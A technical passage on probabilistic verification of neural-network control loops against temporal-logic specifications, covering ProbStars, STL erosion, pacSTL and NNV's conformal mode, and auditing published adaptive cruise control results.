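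The 2023 and 2024 papers compute sets and don't evaluate temporal formulas, but doing so requires only a small extension. If a surrogate outputs the whole trajectory, the same α applies at every time in its reachable set. The margin adds one variable β between −1 and 1 for each component. Kochdumper and Bak's method handles sets of this form, with β as the error variables. If no combination of α and β violates the formula, every trajectory within the margin satisfies it, so the real system satisfies it with a probability at least equal to the margin's coverage.

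That method proves ◇[0,1] (x ≥ −0.2) for every α and β in the earlier example, where the set is x(1) = −α + 0.1β. If the margin has 0.9 coverage, the simulated loop satisfies the formula with probability at least 0.9.

ProbStars help when only some initial states are safe. Let p be the probability that α takes a value for which the formula holds for every β. The system can fail only if α lies outside this set of values or the trajectory leaves the margin, so it satisfies the formula with probability at least p − ε. For □[0,1] (x ≥ −0.5), the safe α values run from −0.5 to 0.4, and their probability under a standard normal distribution truncated to [−1, 1] is 0.508. With ε = 0.1, the lower bound is 0.408, compared with 0.561 for the noiseless loop. The calibration runs must draw initial states from the same distribution as the ProbStar.

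### STL erosion

Sampling is unnecessary if the engineer knows the equations and can bound the size of the noise. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, consider systems of the form

x(t+1) = f(x(t), d(t), t) + w(t),

where d is a bounded disturbance with no known distribution and w is random noise. They make two assumptions. First, f must have a known Lipschitz constant L with respect to the state at each step. Second, the noise must be sub-Gaussian, meaning that it has mean zero and its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. It may be unbounded.

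The method compares each noisy trajectory with the noiseless one that has the same start and the same disturbance d. For constant L and σ, n state variables and a formula with horizon T, all T noisy states stay within distance r of their noiseless counterparts with probability at least 1 − δ, where

r² = σ² (1 + L² + L⁴ + … + L^(2T−2)) × (c₁n + c₂ log(T/δ)).

The constants are c₁ = 2 log(1 + 2/η)/(1 − η)² and c₂ = 2/(1 − η)², for any η between 0 and 1. The sum of powers describes how the loop amplifies noise from earlier steps. Because the failure probability δ enters through a logarithm, making it much smaller increases r only slightly.

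Erosion then shrinks the region of every inequality in the formula by r. For example, pᵀx ≤ q becomes pᵀx ≤ q − r‖p‖, where ‖p‖ is the length of p. Goals get smaller and obstacles get larger, while the temporal operators stay the same. Negations have to be moved inwards first, because shrinking a region enlarges its complement. If the noiseless system satisfies the eroded formula for every start and every allowed d, then by the theorem the noisy system satisfies the original formula with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound holds for each start and each sequence d separately, so it doesn't require a distribution over starts.

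For example, suppose the one-neuron loop starts in [−1, 1], has Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05 at each step, and must satisfy □[0,2] (x ≤ 1.5). Its true Lipschitz constant is 1. For δ = 0.01 and η = 0.05, r is 0.32, so the eroded limit is 1.5 − 0.32 = 1.18. The noiseless states never exceed 1, so the noisy loop meets the requirement with probability at least 0.99.

The bound is conservative. In this loop, a violation would require a single disturbance of more than ten standard deviations, so the probability of a violation is far below 1%. The result depends heavily on L. The easy upper bound of 3 on L from the earlier Lipschitz analysis gives r = 0.71 and a limit of 0.79, which the noiseless loop exceeds. When L is above 1, r grows exponentially with the horizon.

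In one test, a robot with four state variables had to avoid an obstacle for 100 steps and stay in a goal region for ten. CORA verified the eroded formula, so the robot meets the original requirement with probability at least 0.9999. Ma and colleagues also simulated 100,000 noisy trajectories, all of which met the original requirement.

Ma and colleagues' second test used a unicycle with nonlinear dynamics, which had to pass through one goal region before entering another. The new bound gave a radius of r = 0.63, while an older worst-case bound gave 6.91. The goals had radii of 0.7 and 0.75, so the older bound would have eroded them completely. When the Lipschitz constant L is 1, the worst-case radius grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the new radius grows with the square root of that number. They estimated the unicycle's Lipschitz constant by sampling, which can give too low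 a value, so the 0.9999 probability for this system depends on an unproved constant.

Erosion also suits star sets when the plant is linear and noise enters at every step. The verifier then analyses only the noiseless loop, without the extra variables that a ProbStar needs for each disturbance, and each inequality keeps its form but has a stricter limit. However, this method gives only a lower bound on the probability, while a ProbStar would give the probability itself.

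### pacSTL

Krasowski, Dietrich and colleagues (2025), in *pacSTL*, start from reachable sets that already have a two-level guarantee. They assume that independent samples have shown, with confidence at least 1 − β, that a new trajectory stays in the sets at all times with probability at least 1 − ε. They call this a PAC guarantee, for "probably approximately correct". (This β is a probability and has nothing to do with the error variables above.)

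For each inequality and time step, pacSTL computes an interval from the smallest to the largest margin over the reachable set. It then applies the usual robustness rules to both ends of these intervals, also swapping the ends for negation, to get a robustness interval for the whole formula.

The theorem guarantees, with confidence at least 1 − β, that a new trajectory's robustness value lies in the interval with probability at least 1 − ε. This follows from the guarantee for the sets, because any trajectory that stays in them has a robustness value in the interval. The verdict is "true" if the whole interval is at or above zero, "false" if it is entirely below zero, and "undefined" otherwise.

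The sets can have any shape, as long as the smallest and largest margins can be computed exactly. This is possible for linear and quadratic margins on convex sets, so star sets with linear inequalities would work. The guarantee assumes that the distribution of initial states and disturbances stays the same after deployment.

Krasowski and colleagues tested a quadrotor with 12 state variables over five seconds. It had to be above 0.85 metres within one second and stay above that height, never exceed 1.5 metres, and always keep either its linear or its angular speed low. They fitted ellipsoids to 1,500 trajectories and tested them on another 1,500. The robustness interval was [0.035, 0.131], with coverage of at least 90.9% at confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹. Because the whole interval is positive, the quadrotor meets the requirement with probability at least 0.909 at the same confidence.

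Calibrating the robustness value directly, without reachable sets, gave a narrower interval, [0.063, 0.120], and better coverage, 97.8%. The direct method is preferable for a single fixed formula, but it took 6.6 seconds, mostly to generate samples, compared with 0.4 seconds for pacSTL once the sets were available. It also has to be recalibrated whenever the formula changes, whereas pacSTL can reuse its sets. In a ship-navigation test, pacSTL evaluated a collision rule in 82 milliseconds on average, fast enough to run during the voyage.

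The interval can be much wider than necessary. When Krasowski and colleagues drew 150,000 more quadrotor trajectories, every robustness value fell inside it. The extra width comes partly from pacSTL treating each time step separately, which gives it the same problem with spurious traces as the whole-set check. For ◇[0,1] (x ≥ 0) in the one-neuron loop, the true range is [0, 1], but pacSTL would return [−1, 1] and the verdict "undefined", however many samples it used.

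Krasowski and colleagues suggest a way to improve the coverage bound, though not the interval. They identify the two time steps that determine the interval's ends and add up the failure probabilities for those steps only. This assumes that the true robustness values come from the same steps. The method lowered the bound on the failure probability for the ship from 0.041 to 0.036 on average, but raised the quadrotor's from 0.091 to 0.138.

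The pacSTL paper does not compare pacSTL with conformal methods because existing conformal reachability methods generally give only marginal coverage. This difference is more in what the papers report than in what the methods can provide. The Beta formula, which NNV now uses, turns the same calibration scores into a two-level guarantee.

### What NNV offers now

NNV 3.0 introduced probabilistic verification, according to its developers' summary. This conformal method is for neural networks too large for star-set analysis. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the NNV team describes it as an alternative that scales better but offers only probabilistic guarantees.

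The procedure resembles the 2023 method but applies to a network's output instead of a trajectory. NNV samples inputs, trains a linear or ReLU surrogate, computes the surrogate's star set and enlarges that set by a conformal margin. The user must choose the input distribution. NNV's *Conformal Prediction Setup* gives defaults of 0.99 for both coverage and confidence.

NNV reports the two-level guarantee. In an example from NNV's *Probabilistic Verification Theory*, the margin is the second-largest score from 100,000 calibration samples, which gives coverage above 0.9999 with confidence above 0.9995. Tumlin and colleagues required 0.999 for both coverage and confidence and used 9,230 samples for each property. By the Beta formula, that is the minimum number if the margin is the second-largest score.

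In its probabilistic mode, NNV verified three properties of TinyYOLO, a network that detects objects in images, in about two minutes each. It labels these results "UNSAT", the same label it uses for proofs. In a proof, the label means that no input produces an unsafe output. A probabilistic "UNSAT" means that the computed set misses the unsafe region, but that set may omit the outputs of some inputs. A reader therefore needs to know which mode produced the label and, if it was the probabilistic one, the coverage, confidence and input distribution.

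Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) found in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* that NNV ran out of time or memory on surrogates with many inputs. They replaced the trained surrogate with a "clipping block", which uses the convex hull of sampled outputs as the set to enlarge. This removes the surrogate training and the star-set propagation but keeps the same form of conformal guarantee.

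None of this is ProbStar analysis, which Tran and colleagues present as distinguishing StarV from NNV. NNV's conformal mode gives a lower bound on the probability that an output lies in a computed set, but it does not compute the probability that a formula holds.

NNV's published probabilistic examples also concern single networks that classify, segment or detect objects, not control loops. Tumlin and colleagues say that the probabilistic mode can automatically use any feature of the sound mode, but applying the probabilistic mode to a controller at every time step would weaken the guarantee. At a coverage of 0.999 per step, the failure probabilities over 280 steps could add up to 0.28. Each step's guarantee would also assume that the controller's inputs come from the sampling distribution, but the states reached by the loop may not follow that distribution. Calibrating on whole trajectories,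 as in the 2023 and 2024 papers, avoids both problems.

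## Auditing a result, with adaptive cruise control as the case

Two sets of ProbStarTL results for a learned cruise controller are public. One gives the same probability, 0.9512, at four horizons. The other includes a probability that falls where it should only rise. Readers need to do some arithmetic before they can use either set.

### The benchmark

The ego car follows a lead car that suddenly brakes. Each car has a position x, a speed v and an acceleration γ, and responds gradually to an acceleration command a:

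ẋ = v,  v̇ = γ,  γ̇ = −2γ + 2a − μv²,

where μ = 0.0001 represents air drag. Exact star-set analysis needs a linear plant, so in their 2020 tests of NNV Tran and colleagues set μ to zero and held each command constant for 0.1 seconds. Solving the equations over one such step gives, with rounded coefficients,

- γ(k+1) = 0.819γ(k) + 0.181a(k)
- v(k+1) = v(k) + 0.0906γ(k) + 0.0094a(k)
- x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.1v(k) + 0.0047γ(k) + 0.0003a(k).

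A command therefore barely changes the speed during its first step.

The controller is a ReLU network with five layers of 20 neurons. Its inputs are the set speed of 30 metres per second, the desired time gap of 1.4 seconds, the ego car's speed, the distance between the cars and their relative speed. Its output is the ego car's command.

The safe distance is 10 + 1.4 × v_ego, or 52 metres at 30 metres per second. The margin is the actual distance minus the safe distance, and it must stay at or above zero for five seconds, or 50 steps. A car violates this requirement as soon as it gets closer than the safe distance, long before a collision, although Sasaki and colleagues describe it as a check for a collision.

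The benchmark exists in two versions:

| | NNV tests, 2020 | ARCH competition, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead position (m) | 90 to 92 | 90 to 110 |
| Lead speed (m/s) | 20 to 30 | 32 to 32.2 |
| Ego position (m) | 30 to 31 | 10 to 11 |
| Ego speed (m/s) | 30 to 30.5 | 30 to 30.2 |
| Lead car's command (m/s²) | −5 | −2 |
| Margin at the start (m) | 6.3 to 10 | 26.7 to 48 |

Both accelerations start at zero. The last row follows from the others, and it makes the competition version much easier.

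In the 2020 version, NNV found the linear loop unsafe when the lead car started below 27 m/s. When Tran and colleagues restored the drag, every case they tested became unsafe, although at 30 m/s the drag slows a car by only 0.045 m/s². They call this result surprising and note that they had trained the controller on the linear model.

JuliaReach's *Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC)*, a worked example for a reachability tool written in the Julia language, proves the requirement for the competition version with the drag included. The whole analysis takes half a second. It encloses the reachable sets in boxes and checks each box as a whole, which is precise enough because the margin is large. The proof also covers the times between samples.

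### What 0.9512 measures

In the 2025 StarV paper, Tran and colleagues compare ProbStarTL with the method that translates a formula into a ReLU network. They identify the formula used in the comparison only as property φ₃ of the 2023 paper by Hashemi and colleagues.

| Time steps | ProbStarTL probability | Time | Robustness interval | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9512 | 1.8 s | [26.91, 48.22] | 13.5 s |
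| 20 | 0.9512 | 5.9 s | [26.91, 48.22] | 76.0 s |
| 30 | 0.9512 | 9.1 s | [26.91, 48.22] | 137 s |
| 50 | 0.9512 | 29.0 s | [24.06, 44.32] | 357 s |

ProbStarTL was between 8 and 15 times faster, and Tran and colleagues call the two sets of results consistent. They are consistent only if 0.9512 is the input-set mass. All the robustness intervals are positive, so every analysed start satisfies the formula. If 0.9512 were the probability of satisfaction given a start in the analysed set, about one in 20 of those starts would violate the formula, and the two methods would contradict each other.

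The number supports this reading. Four starting quantities, two positions and two speeds, are uncertain. A Gaussian variable lies within 2.5 standard deviations of its mean with probability 0.98758, and 0.98758⁴ = 0.9512. The StarV paper doesn't state the cut-off, so this is an inference, but a coincidence is unlikely. One to six variables with cut-offs at 2, 2.5 or 3 standard deviations give 18 possible masses, and only this one rounds to 0.9512.

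The conditional probability is therefore 1, and 0.9512 is the probability that a start falls inside the box. If the same box represented three standard deviations instead of 2.5, the result would be 0.9892 for the same controller. Any other controller that satisfied the formula from every start in the box would also get 0.9512. This explains why the value doesn't change between 10 and 50 steps. For the whole Gaussian, the probability of satisfying the formula is between 0.9512 and 1, because the analysis leaves out starts with a total probability of 0.0488.

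The robustness intervals also suggest that the comparison used the competition version's starting box. In that version, the margin at the start ranges from 26.72 to 48 metres. The lead car is initially 1.8 to 2.2 metres per second faster, so after one step the range would be 26.90 to 48.22 if neither car changed speed. The published interval is [26.9067, 48.2244]. Gentle braking by the ego car, at 0.4 to 0.5 m/s², would account for the remaining few millimetres. Up to 30 steps, the robustness value therefore appears to be the margin at step 1. By step 50, the lead car has slowed enough to reduce it.

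If φ₃ required the safe distance at every step, including step 0, its lower end would be at most 26.72. So φ₃ must treat the start differently, perhaps by beginning at step 1 or by allowing the car a step to recover. This makes no practical difference here because the margin is more than 20 metres, but it could change the verdict in a test with a margin close to zero.

The comparison is a fair test of speed on this problem, but it hardly tests the probability calculation. When every initial state satisfies a formula, a verifier could get the right answer by returning the probability mass of the input set without evaluating the formula.

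### A probability that falls as the horizon grows

Tran's slides from February 2025 contain a harder test. Their formula, whose English description doesn't match it, is true if the distance is unsafe for six samples in a row, starting at some step up to T. The slides give these intervals for its probability:

| T | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.37 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.41 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 20 | 0.01902 | 0.01907 |
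| 30 | 0.0121 | 0.0125 |

The very large rise from T = 10 to T = 20 is possible because the gap takes time to close after the lead car brakes. An unsafe episode may therefore be far more likely to begin between 1 and 2 seconds into the run than in the first second.

If nothing else changed, the probability cannot fall from T = 20 to T = 30, because every trajectory with an unsafe episode that begins by step 20 also has one that begins by step 30. The probability for T = 30 must therefore be at least 0.01902, but the slides give an upper limit of 0.0125.

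A different algorithm for combining the clauses wouldn't explain this, because a longer horizon adds clauses, which can't reduce the mass of their union, the largest single mass or the sum of the masses. The starting distribution, the controller or the lead car's braking may have differed between the two runs. Filtering could also explain it, since a longer run may drop more unlikely pieces. One filtered ACAS Xu run had an upper limit below the true value, so a similar error is conceivable here.

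The slides mention no change of set-up, but the longer paper they cite, from the hybrid systems conference HSCC 2025, may describe one. Without an explanation, neither 0.019 nor 0.012 is safe to quote as the probability of a long unsafe episode.

These values also should not be combined with the 0.9512 from the StarV paper. JuliaReach proves that, from the competition's starting box, the car never comes too close to the car ahead within 50 steps, and the slides' longest test needs only 35. Unsafe episodes from that box should therefore have probability zero in the slides' tests, so the slides probably describe a different version of the benchmark.

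### Checks that need little or no simulation

An engineer can apply the same reasoning to any ProbStar result:

1. **Raw or conditional.** Compare the result with the input-set mass, computed from the distribution and the cut-offs if necessary. A raw probability can't exceed this mass.
2. **Unanalysed tail.** If the required probability lies between the raw probability and the upper limit for the whole Gaussian, the analysis hasn't settled the question.
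3. **Monotonicity.** Repeat the calculation for several horizons. "Eventually" over [0,T] can't become less likely as T grows, and "always" can't become more likely. In the cruise-control formula, replacing □[0,5] with □[0,6] can't raise the probability.
4. **Complement.** Compute the formula and its negation separately. Their raw probabilities should add up to the input-set mass. A missing clause or a badly estimated mass will usually upset this sum.
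5. **Filtering.** Repeat the run with a smaller threshold p_f. The new interval should lie inside the old one, because the verifier now keeps everything it kept before and possibly more.

These checks can expose an error, but a wrong result can still pass all five. For example, if the engineer entered the wrong braking command for the lead car, the probabilities would all be consistent with each other but wrong for the intended scenario.

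### Independent sampling

Simulation doesn't use reachable sets, clauses or polytope masses, so it can catch mistakes in all of them. It would quickly help resolve the conflict in the slides. In 10,000 simulated runs, we would expect about 190 unsafe episodes (standard deviation 14) if the probability is 0.019, and about 125 (standard deviation 11) if it is 0.0125. It would be best to evaluate both horizons on the same runs, because the count for T = 30 then can't be lower than the count for T = 20.

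The sampler has to use the same convention as the result. To check a raw probability, it should draw initial states from the full Gaussian and count every one outside the box as a miss. If it draws only from inside the box, it estimates the conditional probability. A mismatch that the choice of convention can't explain, like the one for ACAS Xu network 1-6, needs investigating before anyone relies on the result.

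Plain sampling can't check a probability like 3.4 × 10⁻⁹. The event would occur about once in 290 million runs, and estimating its probability with a standard error of 10% would take 29 billion runs. *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis* (Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues, 2023) estimates such probabilities by splitting one rare event into a chain of common ones.

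The method first relaxes the event by shifting its robustness threshold, so that trajectories that come close to the event also count. It then tightens the threshold level by level, choosing each level so that about half of the trajectories at one level also reach the next. The product of these fractions is the probability of the original event. An event with probability q takes about log₂(1/q) levels, which is 29 for 3.4 × 10⁻⁹ and 6 for 0.019.

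The difficult part is drawing samples at a given level without discarding nearly all of them. For this, Scher and colleagues use elliptical slice sampling. Take a Gaussian with mean zero and a vector w₀ of random inputs that already belongs to the level. The sampler draws a fresh vector w₁ from the Gaussian and forms the ellipse

w(θ) = w₀ cos θ + w₁ sin θ.

It then chooses θ at random from the arcs of the ellipse that lie within the level. For a linear system, it finds these arcs exactly by intersecting the ellipse with the boundary of every inequality at every time step. For a nonlinear system or a simulator, it estimates them from a limited number of runs. A loop with a ReLU controller would need the estimation method, which assumes that robustness changes at a bounded rate as the inputs change.

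If each of the 29 levels used 1,000 independent samples, or 29,000 in total, the relative error of the final estimate would be about 17%. Plain sampling would need about 10 billion runs for the same accuracy. In practice the method needs more than 29,000 simulations, because successive samples are correlated and each one takes several simulations, but it still needs far fewer than plain sampling.

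The method also needs only the robustness value of each trajectory, not a list of the polyhedra on which the formula holds or fails, so an error in StarV's list of clauses would not affect the check. To compare the result with a raw ProbStar probability, the engineer should add the limits of the starting box to the event. The result is a statistical estimate, although Scher and colleagues derive bounds on its relative error for linear systems.

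### Rounding and solver tolerance

The proofs behind star sets assume exact arithmetic, but the tools use floating-point numbers. StarV solves its linear programs with Gurobi or GLPK, and both solvers accept points that violate a constraint slightly, with a default tolerance of one millionth in Gurobi. As a result, a verifier can incorrectly determine whether a neuron's input changes sign, or whether a very thin piece is empty.

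How much the solver's tolerance affects a probability depends on the shape of the piece. A thin slab through the centre of a standard Gaussian has mass 3.4 × 10⁻⁹ if it is about 8.5 × 10⁻⁹ wide. The solver's tolerance is over 100 times that width, so the result for such a slab would be unreliable. A corner cut from a box of four independent variables, each truncated at 2.5 standard deviations, has the same mass if its edges are about 0.7 standard deviations long. Moving the corner's boundary by one millionth barely changes its mass.

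Unsafe starts in the cruise-control problem probably resemble the corner, because the worst cases combine a short gap, a fast ego car and a slow lead car. If so, the numerical estimates of the probability masses are a bigger concern than the linear programs. The slides give an interval about 1% wide for T = 10 but don't state whether that width includes the estimation error.

For a yes/no result, the robustness margin indicates how much rounding matters. Over 50 steps of this loop, rounding errors are tiny compared with a margin of 24 metres, but they could matter if the margin were 10⁻⁷. The margin also indicates how much it matters if the car's computer runs the network at lower precision than the verifier does.

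Some tools control rounding directly. According to Sasaki and colleagues, JuliaReach analyses the plant with interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with lower and upper limits that enclose the exact result. When a simulation finds a violation, CORA repeats the run with reachability analysis. StarV users can at least run a problem with both solvers, tighten the tolerances and increase the accuracy of the mass estimates to check that the published digits don't change.

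### Changing the assumed distribution

A ProbStar probability can be numerically exact and still be wrong for real traffic, because it depends on a Gaussian that someone has to choose. With the same box, making all four standard deviations 20% larger would lower the raw probability from 0.9512 to 0.859, and making them 20% smaller would raise it to 0.993. The conditional probability would stay at 1 in both cases, because every analysed start satisfies the formula.

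The choice matters more when some starts violate the requirement. In the 2020 version of the benchmark, the linear loop is unsafe only if the lead car starts below 27 metres per second, so the probability of such a start is an upper limit on the probability of a violation within the analysed ranges. If the lead car's starting speed has mean 28.5 and standard deviation 0.5, the limit is 0.00135. Either raising the standard deviation to 0.6 or lowering the mean to 28.25 increases the limit to 0.0062, which is 4.6 times as high. An error of a quarter of a metre per second in the mean would be easy to make with real traffic data.

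Very small probabilities are even more sensitive to the assumed distribution. For the corner with mass 3.4 × 10⁻⁹, a 10% increase in all four standard deviations makes the event nearly five times as likely. Moving each mean a quarter of a standard deviation towards the corner makes it about nine times as likely. Unless the engineer knows the distribution extremely well, only the order of magnitude of such a result is meaningful, and even that may be off by a factor of ten.

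If 0.9512 is a product of four equal factors, the test used independent distributions for the two speeds and two positions. In traffic, the speeds are correlated because drivers tend to match the speed of the car ahead. Including that correlation in the Gaussian would change the probability mass of the input set, so it is also worth checking.

Testing other distributions needn't take long. Without filtering, the polytopes depend on the starting box, the loop and the formula, but not on the Gaussian, so a tool can compute them once and recalculate only their probability masses for each new mean or covariance matrix. With filtering, it has to repeat the reachability analysis, because the Gaussian determines which pieces it drops. A table of the recalculated probabilities would show how sensitive the result is to the distribution, but bounding the probability for a whole family of distributions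 requires a method like Goubault and Putot's.

### Reading the four kinds of result

Conformal methods can predict a robustness value as well as a set of states. Fan, Qin and Deshmukh (2020) did this across a continuous range of system parameters to find those that satisfy or violate an STL formula. A robustness interval obtained this way covers a new value only with a stated probability, as does the interval that Krasowski and colleagues compute from sampled reachable sets. Neither has the same meaning as an interval from sound reachability analysis, which is the kind in this table:

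| Kind of result | What it asserts |
|---|---|
| All-trajectory check | Every trajectory of the model that starts in the given set, under every disturbance included in the analysis, satisfies the formula. |
| Robustness interval | Every trajectory of the model from the given set has a robustness value between the two ends, so a positive lower end proves the formula for all of them. |
| ProbStar probability (raw) | A start drawn from the assumed Gaussian lies in the analysed set and leads to a trajectory that satisfies the formula with this probability, up to numerical error. |
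| Conformal coverage | If the calibration runs and a new trajectory come independently from the same distribution, the new trajectory lies in the computed set with at least this probability, averaged over possible calibration sets. |
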